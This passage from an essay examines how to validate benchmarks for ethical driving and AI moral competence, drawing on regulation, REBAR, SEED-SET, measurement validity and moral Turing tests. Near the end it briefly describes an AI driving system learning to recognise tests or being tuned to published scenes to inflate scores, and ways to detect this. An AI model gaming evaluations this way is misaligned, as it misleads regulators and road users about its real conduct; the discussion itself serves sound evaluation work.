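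In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the regulation relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on three other requirements. The manufacturer must have a system for managing safety, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe (a "safety case"), and a way to monitor and report on vehicles in use.

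This makes the manufacturer's reading of "competent and careful" important. In May, Britain proposed guidance on the phrase, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises. Under the proposal, the manufacturer should explain how it has defined and applied the standard, allowing for national differences. It could compare its system with a model of a reference driver or check it against a list of behaviours. This flexibility is understandable because no single model covers every kind of road, but two manufacturers could define the driver differently and both claim to meet the standard. An authority could then compare their claims only by judging the definitions.

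Who counts as a road user is partly an ethical question. An expert from Sentient Futures, an animal advocacy organisation, proposed including animals in the regulation's definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours that a vehicle should be able to handle, in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

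### A readiness scale from 0 to 100

Military researchers also have to turn broad principles into tests. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) propose a scale from 0 to 100 for how ready an autonomous system is to act ethically. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the work. The team has demonstrated REBAR on a simulated drone that searches for military targets such as a mobile radar, but presents it as a framework for autonomous systems in general.

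REBAR starts from five principles: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The team breaks these down into 43 key attributes, then 121 behaviours, then 135 observables that software can check in the simulator's records. One observable might be whether the drone detected a certain vehicle. A language model turns a written scenario into a simulation, and other software varies the details to produce thousands of versions.

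Each observable has an "ethical difficulty" between 0 and 100. In the paper's example of detecting vehicles, the difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. Each factor gets a rating, and the difficulty is the lowest of these ratings. A rain level of 1 is rated 20, so the difficulty is 20 if every other factor is rated higher. With no rain, the difficulty is 10, even in the thickest fog at the highest altitude.

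These conditions test how well a drone can see rather than its ethical judgement. A good test should still include fog, because misidentifying a vehicle can have terrible moral consequences. But deciding whether to mark a lorry as a target when a family is standing next to it would be just as hard ethically on a clear day. The team's simulations did also vary how many civilians were present and how near they were.

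When a system passes an observable, it receives a score equal to that observable's difficulty. When it fails, it receives no score, and the rest of the scoring ignores that observable. Each behaviour's score is the lowest among its observables that the system passed, and each attribute's score is the lowest among its behaviours. A separate confidence figure gives the share of observables passed. In the team's worked example, the first two of three observables belong to one behaviour and the third belongs to another.

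| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Observable 1, difficulty 30 | passed | **failed** |
| Observable 2, difficulty 80 | passed | passed |
| Observable 3, difficulty 50 | passed | passed |
| First behaviour | min(30, 80) = 30 | min(80) = 80 |
| Second behaviour | 50 | 50 |
| Attribute score | min(30, 50) = **30** | min(80, 50) = **50** |
| Confidence | 100% | 66% |

When the drone fails the easiest observable, its score for the attribute rises from 30 to 50 and confidence falls to 66%. Its average over both runs is a score of 40 with 83% confidence. If it had passed everything in both runs, it would have scored 30 with 100% confidence.

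Diller and colleagues chose this method because it tracks successes and failures separately, and a reader of both figures will notice the failure. But the readiness level is the most prominent figure, and a buyer who ranked drones by it would prefer the one that failed. The confidence figure also counts every failure equally, whether the drone missed a distant truck or marked a target beside a bystander. If a failed observable scored 0 instead, the second run would score 0 and the average would be 15, which would at least rank the two drones correctly.

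In the demonstration, the drone was good at telling civilians from enemy personnel and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near civilians when it should have held back, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present. They could reach this conclusion because they had written down the requirement to hold back near civilians and scored it separately, whereas a single average over all five attributes could have hidden this failure.

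For cars, the same approach could include an observable such as staying stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out. Writing such lists would take a lot of work, and Diller and colleagues say it requires people who know both the robots and the field they operate in. They also say that simulation can't test some requirements, such as a working physical kill switch.

### Measured outcomes and stakeholders' judgements

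The people who write requirements also have to decide how much each one matters when a system can't meet them all. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines measured outcomes with the judgements of stakeholders, the people with an interest in what the system does. It is designed to need few tests, because tests are expensive.

Their method uses two statistical models. The first predicts the measured outcomes $y$ of a scenario $x$, such as cost or fire damage, and the second predicts how much a stakeholder will like those outcomes, as a score $z$. Since people find it hard to put a number on fairness, the stakeholder compares two sets of outcomes at a time and picks the better one. For a car, $x$ might be the width of the road and the speed of a cyclist, $y$ might be the gap and the delay, and the stakeholder might be a cyclists' group.

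After each round, the method picks the next scenarios by maximising

$$V(x) = I(g_x; y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\,I(h_y; z) + \mathbb{E}[h_y]\,\big]$$

Here $g$ models outcomes and $h$ models preferences. The first two terms measure how much the test is expected to reveal about outcomes and about the stakeholder's preferences, respectively. The third term favours scenarios whose outcomes the stakeholder is likely to prefer. A purely random search would waste many tests on scenarios that reveal little.

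Parashar and colleagues tested the method on electricity grids, a firefighting drone and route planning in city traffic, but not on a car's driving. In the two main studies, GPT-4o stood in for the stakeholders and followed written instructions. In the grid study, the instructions were to put service to neglected areas first and low cost second, and to ignore everything else. The team scored the results with a formula that added points for service to those areas and subtracted half as much for cost. The method found higher-scoring scenarios than rival methods did, especially on the larger grid. When the team replaced the stakeholder who cared about neglected areas with one who cared about cost, the search led to a different grid.

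This is good evidence that the method finds scenarios that fit a given preference, but not that the preference is ethical, since the team wrote both the instructions and the formula for scoring the results. Parashar and colleagues say they do not judge whether any ethical criterion is correct. They acknowledge that a language model's answers may depend on the wording of the prompt, although the results held up when they varied the wording in the firefighting study.

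Another limit of comparing pairs of outcomes is that it doesn't show a regulator whether either one is acceptable. A cyclist may prefer a gap of 60 centimetres to one of 30 but find both terrifying. The method also assumes that the tester knows every relevant outcome in advance. If the tester leaves out passing speed, the cyclist has no chance to say that it matters.

### Where legality and ethics part

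Legal standards are appealing because testers can apply them without first settling a moral argument. This works well for specific duties, such as staying behind a stop line, where a car either complies or doesn't. But such duties are also blunt. Under the Highway Code, a driver may cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist riding at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. If the cyclist speeds up to 12 mph, the same manoeuvre is illegal. A car doing 30 mph would take only about 11% longer to overtake the faster cyclist, so the danger has hardly changed, but the manoeuvre would now fail a test of legality.

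The law needs a line somewhere, and every driver benefits when others keep to it, so a car should not cross it whenever it calculates that crossing would do no harm. But breaking a rule is weak evidence of bad ethics when the rule clearly doesn't fit the case, as with the fallen branch. Testers who gave credit only for legality would encourage developers to build cars that stay stuck behind fallen branches.

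Driving can also be wrong without breaking any specific rule, as when a car drives at exactly the speed limit past a crowd of children on a narrow pavement. British law can cover such cases. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that the careful and competent driver is already the legal benchmark for human driving. Driving that falls below this standard can be an offence even within the speed limit. But someone still has to decide how slowly a careful driver would have passed the children.

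The same is true of "reasonable", "unreasonable risk" and "disproportionate". *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that ordinary traffic calls for practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to see what a particular situation requires. It recommends training cars to behave as if they had this ability, on the grounds that genuine virtue would be too much to ask of a machine. If this is right, no list of duties will be complete, and a tester would need some practical wisdom to recognise it in a car.

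That is a serious difficulty for fully automatic scoring, but less so for the standard itself. Driving examiners and magistrates apply words like "careful" every day. They have to give reasons, other people can challenge those reasons, and past decisions constrain future ones. A regulator could have several trained examiners assess the same recorded drives independently and publish how often they disagreed. If they nearly always agreed that a car had passed the children too fast, its maker could hardly complain that "careful" was too vague to follow. If they often disagreed, the regulator could replace "careful" with a maximum speed.

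## What would make an ethical driving benchmark valid

A valid ethical driving benchmark has to be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and it also has to measure the property it claims to measure. Examiners who nearly always agree about a recorded drive could still all be judging the wrong thing. There is no independent measure of how ethical a car is to compare with its score. Psychologists have the same problem with personality, so they check their tests indirectly, and researchers have begun to apply similar checks to AI benchmarks.

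### Saying what the score stands for

LaCroix requires that any proxy represent the true target and that researchers know what they are measuring. He doesn't describe how to check either condition, but both can be checked.

A tester can check whether a proxy represents its target by finding cases where the two would rank cars differently and seeing which ranking the score matches. The preference distance fails this check because it ranks a car that obeys the German rule on personal features below one that discriminates as respondents did. The check requires only a few cases with a clear answer, not a complete moral theory.

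A reader can check whether researchers know what they are measuring by comparing the quantity they computed with their claims about it. The claims in Takemoto's limitations section match the quantity he computed, but those in his abstract do not.

Measurement theory divides the process of turning an idea into a number into stages, which helps to identify where people disagree. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a four-level version by Wallach and colleagues. The background concept is the broad idea, and the systematised concept is the definition researchers adopt for it. The measurement instrument is the test, and the measurements are its results.

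"Ethical driving", for example, is a background concept that covers everything from yielding to pedestrians to keeping out of an ambulance's way. A team might systematise one part of it as "leaving cyclists enough room that they are neither endangered nor frightened". Its instrument could be 50 overtakes on a test track, with sensors that record each gap and cyclists who rate how safe they felt. The measurements might be a median gap of 1.4 metres and an average rating of 7 out of 10. Separating these steps lets a critic say exactly what she objects to. She might accept the definition but object that every overtake took place on a dry road, or accept the test but deny that room for cyclists is all of ethical driving. A benchmark that goes straight from "ethics" to a survey leaves out the definition, so critics and defenders can easily end up arguing about different things.

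*The Benchmark Trap* cites a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks and concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack evidence of construct validity. That is too harsh for some driving measures, such as the distance a car keeps from a cyclist, which is useful to know even if someone wrongly calls it an ethics score.

### Criteria from a driving study

Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, proposed criteria for a method of finding out which considerations a car's decisions should take into account. They asked 100 people aged 18 to 34 on a university campus to rate the relevance of each consideration from 1 to 5 in a series of traffic scenarios. They then judged their own method in three ways.

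The method had to be sensitive, meaning different considerations should get different ratings. In life-or-death scenarios, the average rating was 4.61 for physical harm and 1.86 for social utility, which covers features such as profession. Participants also had to find the scenarios relevant, and 80% answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked. Finally, participants had to be able to add considerations if they thought the list was incomplete. About half thought it was, and the team added environmental harm and energy efficiency.

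These criteria are too easy to meet. The team set no minimum difference between ratings and counted "maybe" as approval. The criterion about additions is almost impossible to fail, because the method passes whether participants find the list complete or find a gap and fill it. When half of the participants find a list incomplete, that normally counts against its content validity.

Asking people what a test leaves out is still worthwhile, because the team's original list had no place for damage to the surroundings. The makers of a driving benchmark could ask cyclists, wheelchair users and bus drivers, who would probably notice different omissions than students would. A benchmark should also be sensitive to differences between cars. If ten cars drive very differently and all score between 98% and 99%, the scores can't help anyone choose between them.

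### Checks on the pattern of scores

Other checks compare scores with one another rather than relying on what participants think of the test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) includes two of these in its account of construct validity. A score has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same property, and discriminant validity if it doesn't correlate with measures of unrelated properties. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses both to examine 56 AI benchmarks.

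One convergent check is to compare how much room cars leave cyclists with how the cyclists rate those cars. If the cars that leave the most room also get the best ratings, each measure supports the other. If they don't, something else, such as speed, may be frightening the cyclists.

Takemoto's results raise a question about discriminant validity. Larger language models came closer to people's choices, but they also tend to do better on tests of general knowledge. If the preference distance correlates very closely with general ability, it may measure little else. A close correlation would not prove this, because general ability may itself improve moral judgement. A better check would test whether, among models of similar general ability, those with smaller distances also do better on other moral tests. The military scale REBAR has a similar problem if its difficulty ratings mostly reflect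 visibility.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) also lists face validity, which is whether a test looks like it measures the right thing. Crash dilemmas have high face validity because they are obviously about life and death, while a record of gaps and speeds looks like routine engineering data. But appearance is weak evidence, and it may have helped crash dilemmas become popular without the other kinds of validity.

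Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, propose a way of scoring the ethics of software agents, such as one that manages a user's email. They have not yet tested it, but they say they would have to revise it if raters could not apply the criteria consistently, if the supposedly separate dimensions overlapped heavily, or if the scores failed to distinguish cases already known to be good or bad.

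Known cases are easy to produce for cars because a developer can make a car drive badly on purpose. She could take a working planner, set its penalty for passing close to cyclists to zero, and run both versions through the benchmark. If the altered car scores as well as the original, the benchmark isn't measuring consideration for cyclists. A benchmark made only of crash dilemmas could easily fail this check, because its scores depend on whether the car hits people, not on how closely it passes them.

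### Raters and wording

When people do the marking, the percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading. Pallikala and Hariprasad plan to use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each of two raters calls 90 of 100 overtakes acceptable. They agree that 83 are acceptable and 3 are not, so $p_o$ is 0.86. If they had assigned the same numbers of verdicts at random, they would agree in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ of cases. Kappa is then 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22, far below the 0.70 that Pallikala and Hariprasad aim for. The raters agree mostly because they find most overtakes acceptable. Of the 10 overtakes that each rater calls unacceptable, only 3 are the same.

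Errors in the answer key also limit what a score can show. LaCroix and Luccioni cite a finding that an average of 3.3% of labels are wrong in some of the most widely used machine-learning datasets, including ImageNet. A system that scores 98% on such a dataset may be no better than one that scores 97%. Researchers can't estimate the error rate for crash dilemmas.

A language model's score can also depend on how the tester writes the question. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that subtle changes to labels in the prompts for Moral Machine scenarios could change the conclusions about which values a model prefers. With another set of labels, a tester might rank the same two models in the opposite order. Testers should therefore repeat the test with different labels and wording and report how much the score changes.

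### The moral Turing test

Some researchers have used human beings as the standard to try to avoid defining ethical behaviour. In 2000, Colin Allen and colleagues discussed a moral version of the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't distinguish its moral statements from a person's. Because a machine could fail by giving better answers than people do, Allen and colleagues also proposed a comparative version, which the machine passes if judges find its answers at least as moral as the person's.

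Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried modified forms of both with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The 286 American adults in their final sample read ten pairs of short passages about whether an act, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint for drug money, was wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was the best of those written by students in an introductory philosophy course.

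Participants who didn't know that a computer had written any of the passages rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When then asked to identify the computer's passages, they did better than chance. GPT-4 therefore did well enough to pass the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good. The result is mainly evidence of how readers react to text. Armed robbery is also an easy case, and a system could explain well why it is wrong without being able to handle a hard case.

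A driving version might ask people to watch recordings and guess whether a human or a computer was driving. Human driving is a poor standard for this. When an empty Waymo vehicle passed a stopped school bus in Austin, five human drivers passed it too, so nobody could have identified the Waymo vehicle by that decision. People might have recognized a computer-driven car if it always stopped for the bus. The comparative version would avoid this problem, but it would just be another survey of which driving people prefer.

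Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to using imitation as the standard, partly because a system could pass by deceiving the judges or despite inadequate reasoning. They prefer verification, in which engineers would design the system to be transparent and to represent explicitly the norms behind its decisions, so that evaluators could check the decisions against those norms.

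Verification is a valuable addition to road tests, but it can't replace them. It would suit a planner that uses a rulebook. An evaluator could read in the rulebook that avoiding collisions ranks above staying in the lane, then check whether the planner ever reverses that order. In principle, this check covers situations that no road test includes. But a single neural network that turns camera images into steering may contain no explicit norms to read. The check also can't show that the norms are good, since a planner can follow a bad rulebook perfectly and still hit a man to avoid scraping a van. Even a flawless planner depends on information from sensors and other software, so verifying the planner's norms would not have fixed the classification errors that preceded Elaine Herzberg's death.

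### Acceptable choices and the reasons for them

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and other universities argue that current tests can't show moral competence in language models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university, they say a model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, but is competent only if it bases them on morally relevant considerations. Models are trained on so much of the internet that their training data may include the published test questions and commentary on them, so a correct answer can come from memory.

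*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence more loosely, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Read literally, this definition would include a car that reliably gives cyclists enough room for a non-moral reason.

May and his co-authors propose testing models with questions they can't have seen. One such question involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want testers to repeat each question in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Above all, testers should change one detail at a time, including some that matter morally and some that don't. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually more acceptable if it is part of planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no moral difference.

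The same idea works for cars. In this invented example, two cars pass a cyclist in five versions of a scene.

| Change to the scene | Should the gap change? | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Different but equally visible jacket | no | 1.5 m | 1.2 m |
| Billboard beside the road | no | 1.5 m | 1.4 m |
| Cyclist wobbling | yes, wider | 1.9 m | 1.5 m |
| Strong crosswind | yes, wider | 1.8 m | 1.5 m |

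A test that used only the original scene would score the cars equally. The variations show that Car A responds to the cyclist's danger, while Car B responds to her jacket and ignores her wobbling, so the gap it left her in the original scene was partly luck.

The tester still has to decide which details are relevant. That is easy for jackets and wobbling, but harder for a cyclist's age. Leaving a child more room because she may swerve seems sensible, yet the German rule forbids a car from considering age in an unavoidable accident. May and his co-authors also acknowledge that norms vary between cultures and suggest that testers may need separate evaluations for different cultures.

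Some researchers assess a language model's reasoning as well as its answers. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present *MoReBench*, a benchmark for how models reason about moral questions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that tests of whether models match human judgements may miss abilities that models need in real use. Reasoning is part of what the user receives from a model that gives moral advice, but a car's written explanation is much weaker evidence, because the steering software may not use it. It is therefore safer for a driving benchmark to follow Pallikala and Hariprasad's rule for software agents, that raters should judge observable behaviour and not stated intentions.

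### Whether a car needs moral competence

There is a good case for judging an autonomous vehicle only by its conduct. A cyclist who gets enough room is equally safe whatever the vehicle's reason for giving it, and people accept anti-lock brakes without requiring them to understand the value of life. A level 4 vehicle drives only under certain conditions, so testers can cover much of what it will encounter. May doubts that any current AI system has moral competence, and if regulators demanded it, they might keep vehicles off the road that already injure far fewer people than human drivers do.

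The argument for competence is that any test covers only a sample of situations. Car A would probably treat a cyclist well on an untested road, but there is little reason to expect that of Car B. May and his co-authors call competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", and add that showing how and why a model responds as it does would help build public trust.

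The two sides agree that good conduct is the goal but disagree about what evidence is enough to show it. If good conduct is the goal, a car needs competence only in the sense that its driving should change when the relevant facts change and stay the same when they don't. It doesn't also need to understand those facts as a person would, because that makes no difference to other road users.

A regulator needs more of this evidence when the driving is more varied. Testers could try nearly everything that a shuttle circling a single campus at walking pace is likely to meet, and good conduct in those tests might be enough. A taxi service in a dozen cities will meet situations that nobody thought to test. A taxi that stops whenever it is unsure can cause other problems, as Waymo vehicles did when they blocked intersections during the San Francisco blackout.

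### Whether scores predict driving

The most direct evidence that a benchmark is valid would be that cars with better scores later drive better. For people, it is uncertain how well stated moral choices predict conduct. LaCroix and Luccioni warn that people's answers to dilemmas on a questionnaire may be quite different from what they do in the real world. The simulator study by Pradhan and colleagues compared the two directly but was too small to establish whether they match.

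To validate a benchmark for cars, a tester would have to score several systems, record how they drive over the following year, and compare their ranking on the benchmark with their ranking on the road. Even a much larger study of people would not validate it, because that would only show whether the respondents drive the way they answer.

The number of systems matters because a benchmark that measured nothing would still put $n$ systems in the right order with probability $1/n!$. For three systems that is 1 in 6, so even a perfect prediction would be weak evidence. For five it is 1 in 120. Four other orders differ only by swapping two neighbours, so the chance of doing at least that well is 5 in 120, or about 4%. Few companies run driverless fleets, so even five systems would be hard to find. Testers could instead give one planner 20 different sets of weights and compare the versions in simulation,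 but this would show only that the benchmark predicts simulated driving.

The benchmark's designers would also have to choose what it should predict. If it predicts only crashes, it adds no new information about ethics, though it could still be useful for estimating crash rates before a fleet has driven enough miles to measure them. To cover conduct that crash counts miss, it could predict how often a car passes stopped school buses, or how often cyclists report that it frightened them.

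### When developers train on the test

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) names contamination and gamification among the problems that make benchmarks unreliable. Contamination happens when test questions get into a system's training data, possibly by accident. Gamification means raising the score without improving the ability the score is meant to measure. The paper adds that reliability is not the final goal, because a benchmark without these problems can still measure the wrong thing.

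In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A driving system could likewise learn to recognise a test track, and a developer who knew the 50 scenes in a benchmark could tune the planner to handle only those.

Testers can detect whether a car has been tuned to the published scenes by testing it on new scenes of the same kind and difficulty. If a car passes 196 of 200 published scenes but only 162 of 200 new ones, the drop from 98% to 81% is far too large to be chance, so the published score overstates how well the car drives. The drop doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because an honest developer may have used the published scenes to find faults.

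Training a car for a test can make it safer, as when a developer prepares for a school-bus test by teaching the car to stop for every bus in all weather. It becomes a problem when there is an easier way to get the same score. With the preference distance, a programmer can just copy the nine human values. A benchmark's makers could instead publish how they generate scenes, including the range of road widths, speeds and weather, and keep the particular scenes secret until after the test. The easiest way to prepare would then be to make the car overtake well in general.

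### Questions to ask about a new benchmark

1. What exactly does the score measure, and do the title and abstract claim more than that?
2. Why should anyone accept the answers that count as correct? If the only reason is that most people chose them, the score measures agreement.
3. Which ordinary situations are missing, such as crosswalks, slow cyclists, school buses and blocked lanes?
4. Did the makers test a deliberately inconsiderate driver, and did it score badly? If it scored well, ignore the benchmark.
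5. Does the result stay the same when irrelevant details change, and does it change when relevant ones do?
6. If people did the marking, how much did they agree beyond chance?
7. Have systems with higher scores gone on to drive better? A new benchmark will rarely have this evidence, but a regulator shouldn't approve cars on the score alone without it.
8. Could a developer raise the score without improving the driving, and did the test include scenes the developer had never seen?
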